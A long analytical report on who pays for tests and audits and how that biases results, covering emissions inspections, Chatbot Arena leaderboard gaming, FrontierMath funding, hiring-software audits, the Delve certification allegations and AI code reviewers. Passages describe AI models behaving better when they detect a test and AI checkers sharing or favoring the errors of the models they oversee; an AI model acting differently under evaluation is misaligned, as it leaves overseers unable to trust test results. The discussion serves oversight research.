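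A stricter test removed most of the effect. Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets indicators that become ready again only after substantial driving. The rules allowed two unready indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made the trick harder for those. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones. Making an AI test harder to manipulate might therefore reduce leniency even if developers keep choosing their testers.

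Licensing and inspections had not eliminated the problem. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Yet Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition led to at least 39,000 improper passes over the four years. That equals about 2% of the number of failed tests, so competition made testing somewhat more lenient but did not make the results worthless.

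### Factory audits and who pays for them

Changing only who pays may have a much smaller effect than Gujarat's full set of reforms. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for violations such as child labor and blocked fire exits. They recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand buying the goods paid, an average of 5.9 rather than 6.5.

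The study compared audits of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between good and bad factories can't explain the gap. All the data came from one auditing company, so the gap can't be due to factories choosing more lenient companies either. The brands nearly always decided who paid, and the researchers' interviews suggested that this didn't depend on a factory's record. But nobody repeated the inspections, so when factories paid, the auditors may have missed violations or there may really have been fewer. Short and colleagues were mainly studying the auditors, and included who paid only as a control.

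The main results suggest that a reform aimed only at payment would miss other problems. Audit teams recorded 4% fewer violations when a member had inspected the factory before. Teams with both men and women recorded 7% more than all-male teams, a difference about as large as the one linked to payment. Better-trained teams also reported more violations.

The effect of returning auditors is a reason to rotate them, though Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complex fields. An AI regulator could keep the same verification company for several years but change some of the people on its team each year.

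### Repeating a check on AI

The methods used in Gujarat would be easiest to apply to AI detectors. A regulator or a group of universities could set a maximum false positive rate and retest detectors at random on a secret collection of human-written essays. Either could also repeat the tests that Indicator and WITNESS ran on developers' image detectors.

AI safety audits are much harder to repeat than pollution audits. A technician in Gujarat could compare a chimney's emissions with a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic meter, but no instrument can measure "acceptable" catastrophic risk, and two honest experts may disagree about it. Outside auditors of AI also often lack both specific standards and access to confidential information. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit systems they surveyed in other fields had specific standards, and that all of them gave auditors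 some confidential access.

Even when everyone agrees on what to look for, a repeat test may give a different result. Suppose a model has one serious weakness, and a competent tester has a 60% chance of finding it in the time allowed. Two honest testers working independently would disagree 48% of the time. So a regulator can't assume that the first tester hid a weakness just because a second one found it. Paying testers more when they agree could also backfire, because they could earn the bonus by running the same easy tests.

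Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative that might suit AI better, in which whoever hires the checker secretly changes something and sees whether the checker reports it. A regulator could have a developer plant known flaws in test versions of a model. If honest verifiers find 60% of such flaws, they should report about 12 out of 20, while a verifier that hides half of what it finds should report about 6. The developer would have to keep the planted flaws secret from the verifier and make them resemble real ones. Otherwise, the verifier could report the planted flaws and hide the rest.

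Repeating a test also doesn't help if the product can detect it. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that could detect when a test was probably under way and change how the car behaved, as Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains. An honest laboratory could have repeated the test and still got a misleading result. An AI model that behaves better when it detects a test would create the same problem, even if nobody had designed it to cheat. Regulators would need to compare test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

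There may also be too few qualified testers for random assignment to work as it did in Gujarat. The trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and had more willing firms than it could use. If only four firms could audit the leading AI models, a developer would know that each was likely to audit it before long, and could offer all four consulting work. Banning such work, as Raji and colleagues recommend, would help, and so would having a public institute do the repeat tests.

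## What paid testing and certification of AI have shown so far

AI testing has no equivalent of the Gujarat trial, so the evidence on whether commercial interests distort its results comes from individual cases. Taking a developer's money exposes an evaluator to bias, but proving bias requires showing that the published result was more favorable than an accurate test would have been. The four cases below involve a public leaderboard, a mathematics benchmark, audits of hiring software and security certificates. All involve exposure to bias, but only some provide good evidence of distorted results.

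### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began at UC Berkeley in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one AI model will beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. Willison (2025) says in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

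*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena at once, then published only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, the paper traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Counting the site's separate leaderboard for images raises Meta's total to 43. The paper found no private versions from academic labs.

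This is the AI counterpart of ratings shopping. To see how much it could help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the 17-point gap is statistical noise, since each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose which score to publish will tend to choose one that noise has raised.

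The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. LMArena, which operates the site, puts it at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had to assume. If the advantage comes from luck alone, LMArena's estimate looks about right. With an 11-point advantage, a model would win less than 52% of its contests against an equally good model, but it could still gain two or three places where the leaderboard is crowded.

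Developers can gain more by finding out which version voters like best. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help a company identify its best model. That is reasonable if the public gets the version that earned the score, but with Llama 4 it did not. In April 2025, The Verge reported that Meta's second-ranked entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version Meta had released, it ranked about 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and the entry's name did include the word "experimental". The site's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. This is the best evidence of a distorted result in the dispute, because voters later judged the released version too.

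LMArena denies favoring large developers. It says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it helped Cohere, a smaller developer, test nine in 2025. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple versions, which suggests the old policy hadn't made this clear. It also agreed that if more than 10 versions had been in private testing at once, it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score, including those of versions that were never released, but LMArena did not agree to this in its reply.

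Developers also get data from the site, since they can see the questions people put to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain may not carry over. LMArena also says that open models account for 40.9% of the activity, while Singh and colleagues give 8.8%, but the figures differ mostly because they count different models as open. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding those with downloadable weights brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%.

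Several of the researchers who wrote the paper worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely. They disclosed this, and much of their evidence comes from public data.

Chatbot Arena was an academic project for most of this period, so the case does not show that fees corrupted it. But it still needed the big developers, because a leaderboard without the best-known models would attract few visitors. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems may have built up through a series of concessions to large providers. Even an evaluator that charges nothing can therefore let developers select their results.

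The operator now has the financial conflict of interest too. LMArena became a company in 2025 and began selling evaluations that September, with AI developers among its customers. In January 2026 it said that these sales had reached a rate of about $30 million a year. The conflict does not prove that customers rank higher. Researchers could look for bias by comparing each developer's scores before and after it became a customer, much as Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's ratings before and after 1974, but LMArena would first have to publish its customers' names and when they started paying.

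### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote original problems for the test, and Epoch AI kept them off the internet so that models could not learn the answers in training. At first, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

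Epoch AI only then added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support to its paper. In January 2025, after a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's support, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He accepted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Besiroglu said it had verbally agreed not to train on them.

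Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) then said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model trained on the solutions OpenAI had should do better on those problems than on the 50. But this check can detect only fairly blatant cheating, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points if the model's true success rate were 25% on both sets.

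The funding was clearly kept secret. Contributors who might have refused to help an AI developer had no chance to do so, and readers of the December announcement could not know that OpenAI, which reported the score, had paid for the test. There is much less evidence that the money affected Epoch AI's own results. OpenAI produced the 25% figure itself. When it released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the model and reported a score of about 10%.

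The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated either. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing power or used a different selection of problems, and the released model differed from the one from December. But an evaluator that wanted to please its funder would have had good reason not to publish a score less than half the funder's own.

### New York's audits of hiring software

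Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, so the law is an early example of compulsory developer-pays auditing.

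The main measurement is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if the result it publishes is bad.

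For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

The tools may really be that fair, but selective publication could produce the same pattern. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer first decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer that receives a bad audit can decide that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. Suppose 100 employers had audits and 40 got ratios below 0.8. If only 2 of those 40 posted their results, along with 16 of the other 60, the public would see 18 reports, 16 of them with ratios of 0.8 or higher.

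Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. An employer also has little to gain from publishing a poor result, because the fines are at most $1,500 per violation and a rejected applicant could use the figures in a discrimination lawsuit.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since applicants rarely know whether software rejected them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

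That second review is the closest thing in these four cases to Gujarat's repeat measurements, but it tested the regulator, not the bias auditors, and showed that enforcement was weak. To find out whether the auditors were lenient, someone would have to obtain the hiring data and recalculate the ratios, which neither Wright and colleagues nor the comptroller did. The formula is simple enough that an auditor has little room to shade the result, but an employer has more because it can choose whether to publish at all.

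### The allegations against Delve

Delve sold software to help companies get security certifications, mainly SOC 2 reports, and promised that AI agents would cut months of work to days. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026 a former client writing as "DeepDelver" accused it of faking the process. SOC 2 covers data security, not how an AI model behaves. But Delve's customers included AI companies, and some firms that sell security certifications now sell AI certifications too.

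For a SOC 2 report, a company describes its security measures, and an outside accounting firm is supposed to test them and write its own conclusions. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) examined 494 SOC 2 reports from a leaked spreadsheet. Most were apparently drafts, and 493 contained the same sentence about endpoint security. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its systems.

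The leaked reports also gave identical facts, which a shared template explains much less easily than identical sentences about standard measures. The leak included 259 "Type II" reports, which cover how security works over a period, here about three months. All 259 said that the auditor couldn't test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers in that time, the chance that all 259 lost none would be only about 7%. All 259 also reported no security incidents and no significant staff changes.

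Delve disputes the central accusation. Infinity Compliance quotes the company as saying, "We have never signed an audit report", because independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final certifications. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, calls the posts a smear campaign by an attacker who bought the product under false pretenses and stole company data. He says the posts combine fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context, and that every compliance platform provides policy templates.

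Kaushik also concedes in the statement that Delve grew too fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and says the company has dropped some audit firms, stopped any automation that interacts with audits, and offered all active customers a free new audit. Those steps are consistent with serious failings, but Delve also had to reassure customers who might leave. How DeepDelver got the files matters legally but does not show whether they are genuine. The leaked reports support the claim that Delve mass-produced text that auditors should have written. Whether its leaders set out to deceive customers remains in dispute.

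The auditors' role is also unclear. DeepDelver alleges that two firms, Accorp and Gradient, handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months and approved whatever they received. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. Scape, a Delve customer, confirmed in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that Accorp performed its audit and noted that Accorp is covered by the peer review program of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body.

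If the 99% figure is right, Delve was effectively the auditors' most important customer. An auditor that failed one small startup might lose referrals to hundreds more. A rule against financial ties between the auditor and the audited company wouldn't cover this conflict, because the pressure would come from a third company that sold the software and recommended the auditor.

The clients also bore some responsibility. DeepDelver's company bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, with a second certification and a 200-hour security test included. It then adopted ready-made security policies, knowing they were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. In *Delve into compliance theatre*, McKenzie argues that certification rules which spread from company to company have created a market for cheap compliance. A startup that needs a certificate to close a sale may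 care little how thorough the audit was, and the customer that relies on the certificate has no say in choosing the auditor.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certifications may face the liability themselves. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to competing platforms, and the startup program Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. The damage to Delve's reputation did have consequences, but only after someone leaked hundreds of reports together. A customer reading one report could not have noticed that the others were the same.

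The AICPA has since told the accountants who review each other's work to look for this problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which does not mention Delve, says that checking a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, may respond by comparing about five reports from different partners in the firm. Identical risk assessments and tests mean the work does not meet professional standards. A regulator of AI auditors could do the same at little cost by requiring them to file every report and running a simple text comparison.

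### Who pays AI certifiers and evaluators

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A company chooses and pays the body that certifies it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. The certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it. A company can follow a sound process and still have a serious incident, so the break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests in 2026 don't prove that Schellman made a mistake.

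Certification bodies face the same commercial pressure as other auditors. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, told Fathom that there will always be a perception of lost impartiality in "a pay-for-play business". His answer is accreditation, in which another organization checks the certifiers. Accredited certifiers also may not consult on a management system they certify. These safeguards are useful, but Gujarat's auditors also had to be certified and still filed false reports.

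The table compares the usual arrangements for several kinds of check.

| Check | Who pays | Who decides what gets checked | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena's public ranking | The operator, which also sells private evaluations | The developer submits models, and the operator accepts them | Scores for released models |
| Local Law 144 audit | The employer or software vendor | The employer, which first judges whether the law applies | A summary, if the employer posts one |
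| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The company seeking the certificate | The company proposes the scope and the certifier reviews it | The certificate and its scope |
| Commissioned AI evaluation | Usually the developer or the business using the system | The client and the evaluator | Whatever the contract allows |

Some companies sell both the preparation and the audit. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, describes Thoropass as a firm that combines compliance software with its own accounting practice and assigns the auditor on the first day. The profile lists ISO 42001 among more than 30 frameworks the firm supports. Under this arrangement, the auditor works more closely with colleagues whose sales depend on customers passing. The firm is also answerable for both jobs, so it could not defend a bad report by saying, as Delve did, that somebody else had signed it. Nothing in the profile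 suggests that its audits are lenient.

Commercial evaluators of AI systems have more freedom than certifiers because there are few agreed tests. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define what good performance means. This can improve the test, because the client knows its product and users, but it also gives the client a say in the pass mark. A favorable report may then reflect an easy standard, even if the evaluator measured everything honestly. Publishing the standard before the test would let readers judge how demanding it was.

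Ordinary professional rules allow a developer to pay for an evaluation of its own system. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that an established international standard for assurance work distinguishes the party responsible for the thing being examined from the party that commissions the examination, but lets one organization be both. An evaluator can therefore follow the standard while working for the company it assesses. Protection has to come from the evaluator's other duties, including how it gathers evidence and what it tells readers.

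### Who may publish the results

A paid evaluator could report every problem it finds to its client, and the public could still get a false impression if the client controls publication. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says outside assessments may confirm safety claims and add independence "where appropriate". In practice, that leaves the developer to decide when an assessment is appropriate.

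Developers have legitimate reasons to see a draft of an evaluator's report. It may contain trade secrets or explain how to get around a safeguard, and the evaluator may have misunderstood the system. But a developer with the right to remove secrets could also use it to soften conclusions, and readers couldn't tell from the final report. METR, which doesn't charge developers, said in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. That doesn't show that OpenAI changed any finding, but the disclosure let readers take the condition into account.

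A better contract would give the developer a fixed time to object to specific confidential details but leave the evaluator the final say on its conclusions. It would also let the evaluator disclose that a test took place, even if the developer blocked publication of everything else. Otherwise a developer could try several evaluators and publish only a favorable result without anyone noticing.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It requires disclosures meant to show readers the terms on which an evaluator worked. Such a rule would have helped with FrontierMath, where the contract hid the funder's identity from the people writing the problems. But as Bak-Coleman objects, evaluators can still leave out some interests. An incomplete disclosure could do some harm, because readers who think it is complete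 may trust the result more than they would with no disclosure.

Governments are also trying to set expectations. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued a best-practice document for outside evaluators. Government departments that buy AI could strengthen such guidance by accepting only evaluations whose contracts guarantee the right to publish, so a developer that refused those terms would lose the sale.

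## Do a company's own checkers share its AI's errors?

An evaluator can be honest, well paid and free to publish, yet still miss a fault because it makes the same mistake as the system it is checking. The risk is greater when one AI model checks another's work, and greatest when a model checks its own. Whatever led the model to write a faulty line of code may also lead it to accept that line on review. Licensing the checker or changing who pays it wouldn't solve this, because nobody is hiding the fault.

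Code review is a good commercial example. Programmers usually have a colleague read each change to a program before adding it. Companies that sell AI agents for writing code now sell AI reviewers too, partly because people can't keep up with the agents. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the company's engineers were each producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and reviewers were only skimming many changes.

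The table shows published prices from Anthropic's *Code Review*, GitHub, Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026) and OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*. All four companies also sell tools that write code.

| Reviewer | Typical price of one review |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Code Review | $15 to $25 |
| GitHub's Copilot code review | $0.05 to $1 for a light review or $0.25 to $5 for a deeper one, plus computing time |
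| Cursor's Bugbot | $1.00 to $1.50 |
| OpenAI's Codex | Included in paid ChatGPT plans, up to a limit (May 2026) |

In May 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-5.3-Codex as the only model for both code review and cloud coding tasks. GitHub automatically chooses the model for each review and doesn't disclose it, according to its *How model pricing works*. A customer who buys a GitHub review as a second opinion therefore can't tell whether it comes from the model that wrote the code.

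### How shared errors weaken a check

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that makes errors in 100 of 1,000 functions, and a reviewer that misses 10% of errors in code written by people. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the agent's weaknesses, 10 functions stay wrong, or 1%. If the reviewer shares those weaknesses and misses half of the agent's errors, 50 stay wrong, or 5%. In that case, the company could still truthfully advertise that its reviewer catches 90% of bugs in code written by people, although it catches only 50% of those in its own agent's code.

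Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If two models are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of the items, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share on which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the AI and its checker each err 10% of the time, both err on 1% of cases when their errors are uncorrelated, as in the example. With a correlation of 0.44, both err on 5% of cases, so even a partial correlation can make a check much weaker.

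### Models that favor their own answers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output higher than text written by people or other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), an early study of the problem, distinguished it from self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own text. A model can favor its own text without recognizing it, so hiding the author's name from an AI reviewer may not remove the bias.

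A good model often does write the best answer, so it can be right to score its own work highly. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated deserved self-preference from the harmful kind and found that much of the self-preference in capable models was deserved. Harmful self-preference was most common where the model had itself answered badly, which is when a customer needs the check. Stronger models answered badly less often, but when they did, they were more biased toward their own answers. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced the problem.

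Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem of shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

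### Errors that cross company lines

Buyers can't avoid shared errors simply by getting their reviewer from a rival company, because models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of several hundred models. On a leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to that agreement, and about 7 points on a second leaderboard.

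More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. This is a problem for buyers, who will usually want the most accurate reviewer available.

Newer results suggest that the problem persists. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between families on a mix of tests. On a harder test the two were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger experiment, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those problems right.

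The correlation looks even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical figure among people is 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasts are a poor guide to code review, though, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have been wrong about it.

Gorbett and colleagues most directly measured the benefit of pairing models from different families, by having pairs of open-weight models judge the same claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another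 method, it was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

Their formula shows why the gain is so small. If two models each err on 10% of items, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts their shared errors from 4.2% of items to 3.3%. If the outside model errs on 20% of items instead, shared errors rise to 5.1%, so a customer would do better with the more accurate reviewer from the same family. These results weaken one argument for outside sellers, because an outside firm's AI may make many of the same errors as the developer's. The outside firm still has the advantage of having no product of its own to protect.

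### What happens when models review code

The evidence so far comes mostly from exam questions and short claims, and direct tests on code are recent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (March 2026) noted that none of the papers it reviewed had measured the failures that an AI writer and an AI reviewer share when they work without outside checks. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI should replace human inspection, accepts that a reviewer from the same model family as the writer may miss the vulnerabilities the writer tends to create.

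Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review their own and each other's. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but couldn't run it. Hidden tests then checked whether the final program worked.

| Writer and reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failures fixed | Working programs broken |
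|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 |

Codex left 12 of its own 33 failures unfixed, while Claude left 7 of the same 33. Codex could have the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it, but Claude was also the better programmer in this test. The results for Claude's code fit the difference in skill better, because Codex fixed no more of Claude's failures than Claude did and broke 13 programs that had worked. Claude's ten failures are too few to settle the question, and a reviewer that could run the code would probably do better.

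*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) supports combining reviewers. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its independence from Claude. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude.

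Song's study has other weaknesses. It has a single author, and nobody can fully check the Claude reviews because they lack raw output. It also tested planted errors, not mistakes Claude had made, so it provides little evidence about whether Claude misses its own mistakes. A customer who can afford two reviews still has some reason to buy them from different companies, if both reviewers are good.

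### Finding too few faults, or too many

A company that sells both the coding agent and the reviewer has two opposing incentives. Every serious bug the reviewer reports in the agent's work is evidence against the company's main product, so customers would think better of that product if the reviewer missed a few more. But a reviewer that reports many faults looks useful, and each fault can lead to a paid repair and another paid review.

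How a company charges affects which temptation is stronger. Bugbot used to cost $40 per user per month, so extra reviews added to Cursor's costs but not its income. In mid-2026, Cursor began replacing that fee with a charge of $1.00 to $1.50 per run. At those prices, 27 to 40 reviews cost as much as the old monthly fee, and any further reviews bring Cursor more income than the fee did. Anthropic's customers can choose to have a review every time a programmer updates a proposed change. Five reviews of one change would cost about $100 at the middle of Anthropic's price range.

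Sellers can also charge more for more thorough checks. Cursor reports from internal runs that a more expensive Bugbot setting finds 35% more bugs than the default, and that customers resolve about 80% of the reported bugs at either setting. A company in this position could keep its default weak to sell the better version. But the similar resolution rates are some evidence that the expensive setting isn't padding its reports with trivial bugs, since customers would probably ignore many of those.

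Anthropic limits overselling by letting customers cap their monthly spending, showing them how to limit comments on minor issues, and having its agents check suspected bugs before reporting them. According to the launch announcement, its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is good evidence that false alarms are rare, though engineers in a hurry may not mark every incorrect finding. It doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, which is the number shared errors would affect.

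A company whose AI checker reports too many faults isn't necessarily greedy, because it could sell unnecessary repairs without intending to. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers can report faults in correct code, and that asking them for detailed explanations and fixes may make this worse.

### When the person who finds the fault also fixes it

GitHub's reviewer can pass its suggestions to Copilot's coding agent, which prepares the fixes. Anthropic's local review command has an option to apply fixes automatically. This is convenient, but it means the same company both identifies the problems and fixes them.

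Computer repair shops offer a close comparison. For *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers with a known fault to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but more than 80% higher when the shop heard that an insurer would pay. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and overcharging for working time. Programmers who request AI reviews are like the insured customers, since their employer usually pays.

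In *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (2014), Currie, Lin and Meng sent people posing as patients with mild symptoms to Chinese hospitals that earned money from selling drugs. Doctors prescribed antibiotics much less often if the patient said they would buy the drugs elsewhere, which meant the doctor couldn't profit from the prescription. By analogy, a company could buy its reviews from one seller and have another seller's agent make the repairs.

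A business that sells both inspections and repairs can be too lenient instead of selling too many repairs. Most of New York's emissions stations also did repairs, yet they passed cars too easily to keep their customers. A company that earns far more from its coding agent than from reviews may also review too leniently.

A laboratory experiment with 936 participants by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) suggests that liability is the best remedy. Requiring sellers to solve the customer's problem made the market work much better, while letting customers see which service they had received helped little. Competition lowered prices but didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable. Code reviewers currently offer much weaker protection. GitHub warns that Copilot may miss problems and tells customers to add a human review, so customers bear much of the risk of a missed bug.

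Unlike patients and car owners, buyers can test a code reviewer cheaply. A large customer could collect bugs that its programmers found after release, some written by the seller's coding agent and some by a rival's, and run the reviewer on the original code. If the reviewer missed many more of its own company's bugs than equally difficult ones from the rival, the customer would have good reason to use another reviewer, whether the cause was shared errors or favoritism.

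## Does a check sold with the product lock customers in?

A customer whose AI code reviewer misses too many bugs can switch to another the same day. But *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that only the company with the secret key can run a text watermark test. Someone who doubts the result therefore usually can't get a second opinion.

Other checks tie customers to their sellers in less obvious ways. A university may get its detector as part of a larger software contract, a company may have years of records that only its current supplier can search, and a small developer may need a standards body run by its biggest rivals to recognize its signature. Suppose a university would have to spend $200,000 on new training and procedures to switch detectors, and would use the new one for four years. Switching pays only if the new detector is worth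 at least $50,000 a year more than the old one. The current supplier can therefore overcharge by almost $50,000 a year, or let its false positive rate rise.

### One image, thirteen detectors

In the summer of 2026, a fact-checker with a 60 MB video from an unknown source could have submitted it unchanged to Google's and TikTok's checkers, but not to Meta's or OpenAI's. According to the EBU, the first two accepted videos of up to 100 MB, Meta's accepted up to 50 MB and OpenAI's didn't accept video at all. The fact-checker could compress the video for Meta, at the risk of damaging the watermark, and submit a screenshot to OpenAI. If every result came back clean, the video could still have come from another company's generator. Several technology companies would also have received a copy of an unpublished file.

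Trying more detectors also produces more false alarms. Indicator and WITNESS looked for tools from thirteen companies covered by California's law. If all thirteen had a detector with a 1% false positive rate, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would wrongly flag a human-made item is

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%

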